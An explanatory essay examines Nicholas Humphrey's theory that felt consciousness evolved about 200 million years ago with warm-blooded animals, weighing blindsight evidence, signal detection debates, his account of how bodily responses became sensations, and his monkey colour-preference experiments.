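# Nicholas Humphrey on how consciousness evolved, and why he dates it to mammals and birds

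## What Humphrey claims and when he thinks it happened

Nicholas Humphrey, born in London in 1943, is an English psychologist who has spent most of his career studying how consciousness evolved. As a doctoral student at Cambridge, he worked with a monkey whose primary visual cortex his supervisor had removed, and found that she could still use sight to get around. This was the first clear case of what researchers now call blindsight, the ability to respond correctly to things one does not seem to see. Much of his later theory grew out of his work with her.

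Humphrey's theory is about phenomenal consciousness, which means having states with a felt quality, such as the painfulness of pain or the redness of red. He holds that this felt quality is an adaptation, meaning that natural selection favoured it because it helped the animals that had it. In *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), a paper for a Royal Society journal, he says that it evolved late, around 200 million years ago, with the first warm-blooded animals, and he suspects that only mammals and birds have it today.

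If Humphrey is right, most animals that have ever lived felt nothing. A frog with an injured leg would pull the leg away and avoid whatever injured it, but it would feel no pain. Humphrey admits that this conclusion may be unwelcome, and it goes against prevailing opinion. He points out that Britain's Animal Sentience Act recognises lobsters and octopuses as sentient.

Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt argue from the brains and sense organs of early fish that consciousness arose much earlier than Humphrey thinks, with the first vertebrates more than 520 million years ago. Humphrey could not accept that date, because he says that frogs and fish lack the kind of qualitative experience humans have. He says this in an interview that Boag cites in *Observation is all we have* (February 2026).

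### Two kinds of consciousness

Humphrey's claim does not imply a low opinion of frogs, because he distinguishes two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt quality of an experience, such as the taste of salt, which you would struggle to describe to someone who had never tasted it. Cognitive consciousness is having information available for thought, memory and decision. If you see that the front door is shut, for example, you can remember it an hour later or decide not to get up and check. Cognitive consciousness may come with or without a felt quality. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 311*, Humphrey remarks that people have a view about what salt is like, but hardly about what it is like to see that a door is shut.

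For the workings of cognitive consciousness he relies on Global Workspace Theory, a standard model in cognitive science. On this model the brain puts a selection of its representations on display in a common workspace, where a central processor can compare them, combine them and settle on one course of action for the whole animal. Humphrey thinks evolution found this arrangement very early, because it makes animals cleverer and is fairly simple to build. (Artificial intelligence, he adds, already incorporates versions of it.)

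So he is generous with it. Humphrey, in *Our search for beauty is what makes us human*, an interview he gave after the Royal Society paper, grants cognitive consciousness to frogs, snakes and probably bumblebees. The paper itself sorts animals into three classes:

- unconscious animals, such as worms and jellyfish;
- animals that are cognitively conscious and feel nothing, such as bees, octopuses and frogs;
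- animals that are cognitively conscious and also feel, such as parrots, dogs and humans.

Humphrey's middle class, animals that are intelligent but feel nothing, protects his thesis from an easy refutation. If someone shows that an octopus can solve a new problem, or that a bee can learn a task by watching another bee, he can accept the result, since he already calls octopuses highly intelligent, and still deny that the intelligence comes with any feeling. But learning and flexible choice are the evidence researchers most often bring for animal consciousness. Having set them aside, he needs some other behaviour that only feeling animals would show.

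### The quarrel with Ned Block

The distinction looks much like one that the philosopher Ned Block made famous in 1995. Block called a mental state access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. He called it phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in that state. One might expect Humphrey to say that he and Block differ only in their choice of words.

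On The Jim Rutt Show, Humphrey complains that Block confused the field by treating sensations as something the subject has no access to. He asks how we would know we had phenomenal states, and why they would matter to us, if we had no access to them. In his view, a state that no subject knows about would not count as a feeling.

This oversimplifies Block. He argued that the two concepts differ and that the two kinds of state could occur separately, not that people ordinarily lack access to their pains and colours. But Humphrey's three classes do reveal a real disagreement. Two yes-or-no properties ought to give four classes of animal. Humphrey leaves out the animal that feels without being cognitively conscious, because in his theory a sensation acquires its felt quality only when a subject interprets it that way. Block's distinction leaves open the possibility of such an animal. Anyone who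 thinks a raw feeling can exist without a workspace to display it in has reason to look for feeling in much simpler animals and at a much earlier date.

Humphrey now half regrets using the phrase "phenomenal consciousness" and tends to prefer "sentience", by which he means the same thing. He concedes on The Jim Rutt Show that "sentience" is ambiguous too. Many writers on animal welfare use it more narrowly, for the capacity to have good or bad feelings. A creature that saw red vividly but never felt good or bad about anything would be sentient in Humphrey's sense but not in theirs.

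### The date, and where it falls in the history of vertebrates

Four dates are enough to place the claim. The first, second and fourth are conventional round figures from palaeontology. The third is Humphrey's own.

| Millions of years ago | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 520 | Small jawless fish, the oldest known vertebrate fossils, lived in the seas of what is now southern China |
| about 320 | The amniotes, the group that comprises mammals, birds and reptiles, split into two lines, one leading to mammals and the other to reptiles and birds |
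| about 200 | Warm-bloodedness evolved in both lines, on Humphrey's dating |
| about 150 | *Archaeopteryx*, the oldest widely accepted bird, was alive |

On this reckoning vertebrates got by for some 320 million years with eyes, brains and pain reflexes and without any feeling.

The table also shows that "mammals and birds, 200 million years ago" is shorthand, because there were no birds yet. In an excerpt from his book *Sentience*, Humphrey writes more exactly that warm blood evolved independently in the cynodonts, the ancestors of mammals, and in the dinosaurs, from which birds descend. Some dinosaurs must then be candidates for sentience too. The timing is more awkward for his account, because the last common ancestor of mammals and birds lived well over 100 million years before the warm blood that he thinks made feeling possible. Either feeling evolved twice, or it started in a cold-blooded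 animal and warm blood did not start it.

A date like this makes sense only if feeling began fairly abruptly, and Humphrey thinks it did. He sees a categorical difference between animals that are phenomenally conscious and animals that are not, although conscious animals may be conscious to varying degrees. The transition could have taken only a few hundred generations. Humphrey told The Jim Rutt Show that his late friend and collaborator Daniel Dennett disagreed, believing that sentience exists in every degree from the faintest upwards. Humphrey responds partly from his own experience of waking up, when colours and sounds return more or less together. That is weak support for a claim about the Jurassic, since a mechanism that switches on quickly each morning may still have taken a very long time to evolve.

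Humphrey says he is sticking his neck out in giving a date, calls the restriction to mammals and birds a hunch, and describes his evolutionary sequence as "something of a try-on" that can at best be partly right.

### How the account developed

Humphrey proposed his mechanism for how consciousness evolved some thirty years before he dated it to mammals and birds. In *A History of the Mind*, first published in 1992, Humphrey (1998) traced self-awareness back to the primitive pain and pleasure responses of distant ancestors, and told readers to look at raw sensations and leave "thoughts about thoughts" aside. Metapsychology's review of the book quotes him as calling this a radically new line, because he had earlier taken consciousness to be a matter of higher-level thoughts.

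In a 2000 chapter on how sensations became private, Humphrey asks when the change to felt experience occurred but gives no date. He rejects the psychologist Euan Macphail's view that a feeling self can emerge only with language, and leaves the rest of the question for another time. He thought then that natural selection had shaped the quality of sensations while they were still public bodily movements, and had largely stopped acting on them once they withdrew into the brain. He later dropped this idea. In the 2025 paper, he argues that after the withdrawal, small changes to the brain's internal circuits alter what experience is like, and selection can favour the changes that help. His late date depends on this newer view, because if selection had stopped acting on sensations by the time they acquired their peculiar feel, the feel could hardly be an adaptation.

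According to John Searle's hostile review of *Seeing Red* (2006) in The New York Review of Books, Humphrey argued in the book that consciousness evolved to create a self whose life is worth pursuing. Searle also reports that Humphrey held that all consciousness is sensation and that perception is never conscious. On that view, an animal without felt sensations would have no consciousness of any kind, which is very different from what Humphrey says about frogs and snakes in recent interviews.

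In his 2011 book *Soul Dust*, Humphrey described consciousness as a "magical-mystery show" that we stage for ourselves inside our own heads and that makes us feel special. He was still vague about which animals have it. The review in Standpoint describes the basic kind of consciousness, the awareness of a drawn-out present moment, as one that humans probably share with many animals. That could mean mammals and birds, but the phrase doesn't single them out. "The Invention of Consciousness", a 2017 paper in the philosophy journal *Topoi*, used "invention" in two senses, presenting consciousness as both a useful device and a made-up story. Humphrey has since backed away from the suggestion that experience is an illusion.

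Humphrey introduces both the date and the argument from warm blood in *Sentience* (Humphrey, 2023), which came out around the turn of 2022 and 2023. The Royal Society paper of November 2025 keeps both and adds that animals that don't feel may have cognitive consciousness, a possibility Humphrey says he has only recently accepted. The interviews since then change the emphasis more than the content. He tells Boag that sentience is a fairly recent invention driven by the demands of social life, and that newborn babies, whose cortex is not yet working properly, don't have it. In the later conversation, he softens his claim that "only" mammals and birds are sentient to "chiefly, and perhaps exclusively".

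Humphrey's proposed mechanism does not determine when consciousness evolved. For decades, he explained how bodily responses became private sensations without mentioning body temperature in that explanation. A reader can accept the explanation and still think he dates its last stage to the wrong period.

### The argument in steps

Humphrey's argument has seven steps. In the first four, he explains how feeling could have evolved and what it was good for, and these steps would fit almost any date. In the fifth and sixth, he gives the date and the list of animals.

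1. Sensation, which represents what is happening to me, is a different thing from perception, which represents what is out there in the world. Blindsight shows that perception can carry on without felt sensation.
2. Sensations descend from bodily responses to stimuli. An animal came to represent what was happening to it by monitoring its own commands for those responses, and later the commands stopped reaching the muscles and went to the brain's map of the body.
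3. This closed a feedback loop inside the brain. Activity in the loop could sustain itself and settle into complex patterns, and the subject reads one special kind of pattern as a sensation with a mysterious felt quality.
4. The felt quality was useful. It gave the animal a self that mattered to it, and a way of working out what other animals were feeling by imagining itself in their place.
5. Warm blood, about 200 million years ago, provided both the need and the means. Animals that no longer depended on the weather had more use for a strong sense of self, and nerves that conduct faster at a higher temperature made the feedback loops more likely to fire up.
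6. Because selection can only favour what has effects, feeling must show somewhere in behaviour. Humphrey looks for animals that seek out sensations for their own sake, keep a sense of their own identity and understand what others feel. He finds them among mammals and birds, and he doesn't find them among lizards, frogs, lobsters or octopuses.
7. Phenomenal consciousness therefore began with the warm-blooded animals, and did not begin with the first vertebrates or build up by degrees. This last step assumes that feeling is the sort of thing that starts on a particular branch of the tree of life, and that evidence from living animals can tell us which branch.

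## Blindsight and the split between sensation and perception

Humphrey starts from the claim that perception can continue without felt sensation. His evidence comes mainly from a monkey and a few people who lost the primary visual cortex (also called V1 or the striate cortex), the area at the back of the brain where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex.

### Helen

As a student, Humphrey worked with a rhesus monkey called Helen. His supervisor, Lawrence Weiskrantz, had removed V1 from both sides of her brain. When Humphrey met her a year after the operation, she seemed completely blind.

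Humphrey had a reason to doubt that Helen was blind. Mammals have two main pathways from the eyes into the brain. One leads to the optic tectum, a midbrain structure called the superior colliculus in mammals, and descends from the visual system of fish, frogs and reptiles. The other, which Humphrey calls the newer one, leads to the cortex. The surgery had disabled the pathway to the cortex but left the older one intact. If a frog can see with its tectum, he thought, perhaps Helen could too.

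While Weiskrantz was away at a conference, Humphrey sat with Helen and played with her, giving her a treat whenever she tried to engage with him by sight. Within a few hours she began reaching for pieces of apple in his hand, and by the end of the week she would touch a small light when it flashed. After seven years she could run around a cluttered arena, avoid the obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. *New Scientist* put her on its cover in 1972 as "A blind monkey that sees everything".

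The headline exaggerated, since Humphrey (1974), in *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex*, describes her recovered sight as effective but limited. He concluded that she had kept "ambient vision" (roughly, knowing where things are) but had permanently lost "focal vision" (examining what they are). *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage* reports that she could find her way around but could not recognise faces or food. Humphrey also says that Weiskrantz had removed her striate cortex "almost totally". This matters because critics of this research have long suspected that surviving scraps of V1 account for some of the remaining vision.

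Humphrey came to believe from Helen's manner that she had no experience of seeing. She seemed strangely unsure of herself, and when she was upset or frightened she stumbled about as if in the dark. He took this to mean that she doubted she could see. He calls this a hunch, and the evidence seems too weak to make it more than that, since a monkey with dim but conscious sight might also lose confidence when frightened.

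*Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* (Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and better way to test whether monkeys are aware of what they see. A monkey earns a reward for locating a target or, on trials without a target, for making a separate "opt-out" response. After losing V1 on one side, monkeys opt out even when there is a target in the affected half of their visual field, but the same monkeys locate the target when they can't opt out. They behave like a person who denies seeing anything and then guesses right. But a monkey might also behave this way if it saw the target too faintly to risk passing up the opt-out. Monkeys can't explicitly deny that they see, as *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* points out, so researchers turned to people.

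### DB and later patients

Doctors had described soldiers with sight of this kind as early as 1917, according to Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*. In 1973 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that a patient had a slight tendency to look towards things he did not report seeing. Weiskrantz then began testing a man known as DB, who had lost the sight of one half of his visual field after surgeons removed a growth affecting his visual cortex. (Humphrey's 2025 paper puts the damage on the left of the brain. The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), puts it on the right.)

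DB insisted that he saw nothing there, but Weiskrantz asked him to guess anyway. When DB moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, they matched its position only weakly. When he pointed with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. He could also guess well above chance whether Weiskrantz was showing him an X or an O, or a horizontal or a vertical line, and he did better with bigger figures. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* summarizes the experiments this way. Weiskrantz named the ability blindsight. DB was astonished by his correct answers and did not regard them as his own doing. Humphrey later treated this reaction as a clue to what sensation is for.

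DB's denial was less complete than most retellings suggest. Phillips notes that in the original experiments DB spoke of a "feeling" that the figure was "smooth" when it was an O, or "jagged" when it was an X. He also didn't see shapes. When Weiskrantz later matched the orientations of the lines in the figures, DB's guesses fell to chance. He couldn't tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. Tests done after that suggested that he had recovered some ordinary sight, or had never entirely lost it.

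The most studied blindsight patient is a man called GY. A traffic accident when he was eight destroyed nearly all of V1 in his left hemisphere, and he says he has lost all vision to his right. Yet in some conditions he can tell which way something is moving almost every time. About 60% of people who lose conscious vision after damage to V1 have blindsight, according to Bhatla and colleagues.

TN is closer to Helen than the others, because two strokes destroyed V1 on both sides of his brain. He can walk down a corridor full of obstacles without help. When Humphrey examined him, TN said he no longer had visual sensations anywhere, but he recognised facial expressions, named colours correctly, and commented unprompted on what was in front of him. *On the bright side of blindsight* (de Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna, 2024) reports that he picked out coloured objects, particularly red ones, slowly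 and with effort, and said he was fully aware of the colour.

*Sentience* also describes H.D., a woman whose corneas became scarred when she was three. Surgeons restored them when she was 27. Afterwards she could point to objects and avoid obstacles, but she said seeing had no felt quality for her and was convinced the operation had failed.

### From the monkey to the frog

When you look at a ripe apple, Humphrey would say, you perceive that the apple is red, which is a fact about the world. You also have a sensation, which is about the red light reaching your eyes and how it makes you feel. DB could say which way a line was pointing while denying that anything visual was happening to him. So in Humphrey's terms, he perceived the line without having a sensation.

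From there Humphrey reasons roughly as follows:

1. Since DB and others can tell what is in front of them without any visual sensation, perception can occur without sensation.
2. With V1 gone, these patients and Helen see by means of the old pathway through the midbrain.
3. Fish, frogs and reptiles also see by means of that pathway, and a frog has never had the cortical one.
4. So there is probably nothing it is like for a frog to see.
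5. There is probably nothing it is like for a frog to taste, hear or feel pain either.

Humphrey shows a film of Helen reaching for peanuts beside a film of a bullfrog catching ants with its tongue. He says that since we must assume Helen felt nothing as she looked, we should conclude the same about the frog.

Now that Humphrey accepts cognitive consciousness without feeling, he sees Helen differently too. Rewatching his films of her, he noticed her dithering. She stops at an obstacle, leans left, leans right, and then goes left. She stares at a peanut just out of reach, gets ready to reach for it, and decides against it. He now thinks she was cognitively conscious of what she saw. Most patients deny any awareness, he suggests, because normal sight in the other half of the visual field masks the little they have. TN, who has no normal sight in either half, talks freely about what he sees.

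This makes the claim harder to test. If a patient says "I was aware of something", Humphrey can now agree but say that the awareness was cognitive and had no felt quality. Only a report that the awareness felt like something would count against him.

### Is blindsight unconscious?

Phillips thinks that patients with blindsight see consciously, but that their sight is very poor and unlike ordinary sight, and that they are too cautious to call it seeing. He bases his argument on signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can detect something from how willing they are to say so.

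The theory assumes that a person's senses deliver a signal of some strength on every trial. When there is nothing to see, the signal is pure noise and is usually weaker than when there is a stimulus. In the simplest version, the signal's strength varies from trial to trial along two bell curves of the same width, one for trials with a stimulus and one for trials without. The person's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The person says yes only if the signal is stronger than some criterion, and c is how far that criterion lies above the midpoint between the curves, so a cautious person has a high c.

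Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's c was about 1.87 when he had to say whether a stimulus was there. It was close to zero when he had to say which of two time intervals contained it, because then he could simply pick the interval with the stronger signal. Suppose his d′ was 1. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the theory predicts:

- he says yes to Φ(d′/2 − c) of the stimuli, which is about 9%;
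- he picks the correct interval Φ(d′/√2) of the time, which is about 76%.

Someone with these numbers would look like a blindsight patient. They would say they had not seen most stimuli and then guess well about them, even though both answers were based on the same signal. Phillips says this signal is conscious.

If he is right, patients should admit to more awareness when something makes them less cautious, and they often do. In one experiment, Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright light in GY's blind field and told him to press a button when he saw something. He hardly ever pressed it. When they told him to press it when he was "aware" of something, he responded across large parts of the same field. In another experiment, GY had to say when a black circle had flashed. When he was told in advance where it would be, he was right 98% and 97% of the time at two locations. He reported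 awareness on 65% and 62% of trials, and said he was "seeing a lot". He has compared moving things to a black shadow against a black background.

Scales with more than two answers have a similar effect. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient called GR, but then found that her ability to tell stimuli apart did not seem to be unconscious. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested a woman called SL, whose left V1 was completely destroyed. When she could only answer "seen" or "guessed", her guesses included trials that she would call weak experiences on a four-point scale. When she reported no experience, she did no better than chance.

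Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021), accept that patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast, high-contrast ones. They rest their case on faint stimuli that are still or slow-moving. They argue that a vague awareness that one of these is there can't explain how a patient knows which of two things it is. They also point out that SL was at chance in four of her five tasks while reporting awareness more than half the time, so her awareness can't have helped her much.

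Phillips answers the point about vagueness by arguing that, in a task with two possible answers, one stimulus only has to stand out more than the other. GY explained that he could tell red from green because red gave him a stronger feeling. He also scored 92% at telling red from blue, but dropped to 48%, which is chance, when he kept his eyes shut until the colour was already on the screen. So he seems to have detected how strongly something appeared, without seeing its colour.

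The experiment that I find hardest to square with simple caution compared GY's two half-fields. — 

Navindra Persaud and colleagues showed him weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he scored equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers for the blind side, so he wasn't generally timid about them, but his high bets there matched his correct answers less well. Michel and Lau conclude that he knew he was doing well overall but couldn't tell on which trials. Phillips replies that equal scores don't imply equal experiences. A colour-blind driver and a driver with normal sight can both tell that a traffic light means stop, but the colour-blind driver goes by the light's position.

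Phillips also disagrees with Michel and Lau about how to explain an oddity in GY's results. In theory, d′ should be √2 times larger when someone chooses between two intervals than when they answer yes or no. GY's results fit this rule for moving stimuli. For still ones, he did worse at yes-or-no than the rule predicts, as if he had information that he could use for guessing but not for detecting. Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that his criterion varied from trial to trial. If it varies with a standard deviation of s, the measured yes-or-no sensitivity shrinks to d′/√(1 + s²), even though his signal is as good as before. Phillips accepts this explanation. Michel and Lau ask why the criterion should vary only for still stimuli, and suggest that GY has no conscious experience of them to steady it.

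Michel and Lau think the brain may also have a perceptual criterion, a level that a signal must reach before there is any experience at all. A patient whose signals fall below that level could give exactly the same answers as one who is merely reluctant to say yes, so signal detection theory alone can't distinguish the two.

Recent work has made complete unawareness look less common. All eight patients in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025) reported some conscious vision or non-visual sensation in the blind field, four on more than a tenth of trials and the other four less often. Kronemer's slides *Residual visual conscious perception in cortical blindness* (2026) quote the remark "I had a sensation but never saw", nearly the reverse of how Humphrey describes blindsight. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026)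 leans towards explaining blindsight as weak conscious vision but does not rule out unconscious vision.

The mouse experiments by Bhatla and colleagues point the other way. They trained mice to run to a target on the left or right, or to a central one if neither side had a target. After losing the left V1, mice mostly ran to the centre even when there was also a target on the right. But when the right-hand target appeared alone, many ran to it. Of 16 mice, 14 counted as blind on the right, and 8 of these showed blindsight-like behaviour. To check whether faint vision would produce the same pattern, the researchers dimmed the right-hand target for intact mice. These mice ran right no more often for a dim target on its own than for a blank screen. This is evidence against a simple loss of brightness or salience. It is weaker evidence against Phillips, who thinks blindsight differs in kind from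 dim normal sight.

Humphrey's argument requires only some cases of perception without sensation, and there may well be some. But the best candidates involve faint, still patches on a screen, whereas frogs hunt moving insects. GY most often reports being aware of things that move fast. So if his sight is a guide to the frog's, it doesn't clearly suggest that the frog feels nothing.

### What Helen can tell us about an intact frog

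Blindsight also probably doesn't depend on the old pathway alone. *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia* (2025) compared brain scans from 39 patients with their performance on up to three tests of sight in the blind field. The amount of damage to V1 made no difference. Performance on all three tests was severely reduced by damage to hMT+/V5, a cortical area that processes motion, or to the optic radiation, the bundle of fibres that carries visual signals from the thalamus to the cortex. Frogs don't have either of these structures. Helen lost V1 but kept other visual areas of the cortex, which signals can reach without passing through V1. So Humphrey can't assume that she and the bullfrog used the same brain structures to see.

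However, *Have I Been Touched?* notes that blindsight can survive a hemispherectomy, in which surgeons remove or disconnect the cortex of a whole hemisphere. This suggests some blindsight needs no cortex on the damaged side. But these patients still have the cortex of the other hemisphere, and frogs have nothing like it.

Removing V1 also kills cells in the part of the thalamus that supplies it, and even in the retina. In the mice, Bhatla and colleagues found that destroying V1 alone did not cause lasting blindness if that part of the thalamus survived. GY's brain has also reorganised some of its connections since his childhood accident. Helen therefore had an injured monkey visual system rather than a working frog one.

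In a frog the tectum does most of the visual processing, and the rest of the animal has evolved around it. In a monkey it works alongside a huge visual cortex. A monkey's blindsight therefore may not show what a tectum can do when it is the main organ of sight, just as a right-handed person's bad writing with the left hand doesn't show that left-handed people write badly. Blindsight is very poor sight, with sensitivity to contrast about a hundred times lower than normal. Helen could not recognise faces, whereas archerfish can learn to tell one human face from another.

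Good eyesight doesn't prove that a fish feels anything, and Humphrey would say that it is simply better perception. But DB may have denied seeing because his injury cut off the parts of his brain that control speech from whatever was going on in his midbrain. An intact fish has no such break between its tectum and the rest of its brain. Humphrey would reply that a sensation nobody has access to is not a feeling, but that reply concerns DB's midbrain and leaves open what a fish has access to.

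Helen's case still shows that we can't assume seeing feels like anything to an animal just because it finds food and avoids obstacles by sight. But Humphrey needs other evidence to conclude that a frog feels nothing.

### Hearing, touch, smell and pain

Humphrey extends his conclusion from the frog's sight to its taste, hearing and pain in a single sentence. Later in the paper, when he suggests that newborn babies have blindsight, he admits it is "an open question" whether the same holds for all the senses.

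Some evidence suggests that the split might also occur in hearing and touch. A few people with damage to the auditory cortex react to sounds and do well when made to choose between answers, yet report hearing nothing. Neurologists have described similar cases involving touch. But these patients are much rarer than people with blindsight. This kind of deafness usually requires damage on both sides of the brain, and sometimes even that doesn't cause it.

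Smell doesn't fit the argument well, because it has no old midbrain route for a newer one to replace. In both fish and mammals, signals from the nose go to the olfactory bulb and then straight into the forebrain. So we can't learn much about whether a fish experiences smells from the effects of losing the visual cortex.

Pain matters most to anyone deciding how to treat a fish. People whose spinal cord has been cut may still pull a foot away from a pinprick they can't feel, so a body can respond to injury without pain, but only by reflex in this case. Blindsight is impressive because DB could do much more than react by reflex, and Humphrey's paper describes no comparable patient who locates and judges injuries accurately while feeling no pain.

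### The trouble with birds

Birds are the awkward case, because Humphrey says they are sentient and many of them see largely by way of the tectum. In pigeons, the main visual pathway runs from the eye to the tectum, then to a part of the thalamus called the nucleus rotundus, and on to a region of the forebrain called the entopallium. A second pathway bypasses the tectum and reaches a different part of the forebrain, the Wulst, much as the mammalian pathway reaches V1. Damage to the pathway through the tectum generally harms a pigeon's ability to tell patterns apart much more than damage to the Wulst. (Owls rely more on the Wulst.)

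If seeing through the tectum meant seeing without feeling, pigeons would have something like blindsight. Humphrey doesn't discuss this in the Royal Society paper. He could answer that a pigeon's tectum only passes signals along, and that the forebrain turns them into sensations. Some support for this comes from recordings, cited by Bhatla and colleagues, in which birds' brain activity tracked what appeared to be conscious vision.

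But lizards and turtles also send visual signals from the tectum through the thalamus to the forebrain, along a route that corresponds to the pigeon's. They also have a second pathway that bypasses the tectum. The wiring from the eye therefore doesn't justify drawing Humphrey's line between pigeons and lizards. He has to find the difference in what their brains do with the signals after they arrive.

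## How a bodily response could have become a sensation

Humphrey thinks that sensations evolved from the small movements simple animals made when something touched them, shone on them or stuck to them, and that these responses later became internal to the brain.

### Sensing as something the animal does

In "How to Solve the Mind-Body Problem", a paper that drew replies from ten commentators, Humphrey (2000) argues that acting comes before sensing. Most people would say the reverse, that light reaches your eye, your brain receives a signal, and you have a sensation of red before you do anything about it.

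Humphrey starts from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who noted that "I feel a pain" has the same grammar as "I see a tree", but that the pain, unlike the tree, does not exist apart from the experience of it. Reid concluded that to feel a pain is to be pained. Humphrey thinks this is too passive and prefers "paining". On his account, your brain directs an evaluative response at the affected part of your body, and the pain you experience is your reading of that response. He calls the response "sentition", to rhyme with volition and cognition.

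William James made a similar proposal about emotions in 1884, arguing that we feel afraid because we tremble. But James thought the feeling came from changes in the body, whereas Humphrey thinks it comes from the brain's commands. This makes Humphrey's version harder to refute. People who wake during surgery while a drug has paralysed their muscles can still feel pain, and Humphrey can say that their brains are still issuing the commands.

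To support the idea, he compares feeling a pain in your hand with waving your hand. Both belong to you, involve a particular part of your body and are happening now. Each also has its own style, since a wave differs from a smile much as a pain differs from a smell. And you know all this without working it out. The first three parallels prove little, because a bruise on your hand shares those features and isn't something you do. The last parallel is more interesting, because people seem to know what they are doing in a way they don't know about their bruises.

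### Red light on a simple animal

Humphrey asks the reader to imagine an amoeba-like animal drifting in an ancient sea. In his example, red light is bad for the animal and falls on one side of it.

At first the patch of surface under the light wriggles away, and the rest of the animal takes no part. Humphrey says that it "wriggles redly", meaning that natural selection has fitted this particular wriggle to red light and a different one to salt. Animals that reject harmful things and accept useful ones survive more often. When the wriggle is over, nothing in the animal records that it happened. (Something like this still exists. The spines and tiny pincers of a sea urchin react to touch even on a piece of shell that has broken off.)

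Next, control moves to a central cluster of nerve cells, which receives a signal from the lit patch and sends a command back to it. Humphrey says little about why this helps, but an obvious advantage is that the two sides of the body no longer work against each other. A leech responds this way when you touch it, bending its body away from your finger. The response is still a reflex, and Humphrey says in the Royal Society paper that the animal holds none of its meaning "in mind".

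Later the animal's life becomes complicated enough that it would make better decisions with a record of what is affecting it. If it is issuing the command for a red wriggle on its left side, then red light must be falling on its left side, and the light must be bad. So the animal only has to send a copy of the command, which biologists call an efference copy, to another part of its brain and work back from the response to the stimulus. Humphrey considers this the ancestor of sensation, but it doesn't yet have any felt quality.

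Then the wriggle becomes a nuisance, for example when an animal creeping up on its prey has to keep still while the light changes. But if the animal stopped issuing the command, it would also lose its record of the light. Humphrey explains in his answer to the commentators, *In Reply*, that it needs this record partly to check its perception. Perception mixes the evidence of the senses with memory and guesswork, so the animal needs something to tie it to the present moment. The solution, which Humphrey calls privatisation, is to go on issuing the command without moving.

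Humphrey has described the change in wiring in two ways. In 2000 he proposed that the commands for the bodily response stopped closer and closer to the brain along the incoming sensory nerve, until the whole circuit lay inside the brain. In the 2025 paper, the commands begin to target the brain's map of the body, where signals from the sense organs arrive. The older version is more gradual, which makes it easier to imagine each stage working.

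Finally, the command and the map form a feedback loop. The command changes the activity in the map, which changes the signal that gave rise to the command. Humphrey points out that there had always been some feedback of this kind, since a wriggle alters the stimulation that caused it, but the route through the body was too long and slow for it to have any interesting effect. Inside the brain, the route is short enough for activity to sustain itself. The steps so far explain how an animal could represent a stimulus and its own evaluation of it, but not why any of this should feel like something. Humphrey relies on the effects of the loop to explain that.

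The weakest step in Humphrey's account is privatisation. By then the animal can already learn about the light from its copy of the command. To stop squirming, it need only block the command on its way to the muscles. The human brain does this in dreaming sleep, when it keeps issuing commands to move but the brainstem blocks them. Sending the command to the body map is an extra change, and the loop depends on it. Humphrey's reason for it seems to be that the command must still be directed at a place on the body, but the copy already contained that information. He says the loop came about "as luck would have it", and his account may depend on that luck.

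### Do monkeys dislike red?

If sensations began as ways of accepting or rejecting a stimulus, some of that response might survive. Plain coloured light might please or upset an animal even when there was nothing to see in it. Humphrey had run experiments on this about twenty years before he published the theory.

In *Colour and Brightness Preferences in Monkeys* (1971), Humphrey introduced a method for finding out which simple lights monkeys prefer. He let them choose the colour of the light on a wall of their test chamber. According to a summary in *Spontaneous color preferences in rhesus monkeys*, by Skalníková, Frynta and colleagues, the monkeys preferred blue and avoided red. In a separate 1975 experiment, four rhesus monkeys liked blue best, then green, then yellow, and red least.

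The next year Humphrey (1972), in *'Interest' and 'pleasure'*, separated two reasons why a monkey might choose to look at something. One was how much information it contained. The other was how pleasant it was, which depended on qualities such as colour and brightness. Interest in an unchanging picture soon faded, but the pleasure or displeasure stayed the same. Monkeys chose a film tinted red over a plain white field, so their interest outweighed their dislike of red.

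Humphrey and Keeble then tried to measure preference more directly, in an experiment they published in 1978. They used a box with two chambers joined by a short tunnel, and expected a monkey to settle in whichever chamber it liked better. But the monkeys went back and forth perhaps ten times a minute, even when the chambers were very different. Any preference showed only in how long they stayed on each visit. So the researchers stopped trying to measure preference, made the chambers identical, and timed the visits of seven young male rhesus monkeys. Each monkey had ten five-minute sessions in red light and ten in blue.

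However long a monkey had already been in a chamber, it was just as likely to leave in the next few seconds. The half-life of the stays, meaning the time it took for half of them to end, was 5.5 seconds in red light and 7.9 seconds in blue. The chance of leaving was therefore about 12% each second in red and about 8% in blue. All seven monkeys moved sooner in red, which would happen by luck once in 128 times. Louder noise also made monkeys leave sooner, with half-lives of 5.2 seconds at 90 decibels and 7.8 seconds at 60.

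Humphrey and Keeble suggested that monkeys keep checking on places they can't see, and check more often when the light or noise makes a change seem likely. They did not conclude that red was unpleasant. Red goes with dusk and dawn, when predators are active, and with fire, blood and stinging insects, while blue goes with little besides the midday sky. An expectation of change is about the outside world, so in Humphrey's later terms it belongs more to perception than to sensation.

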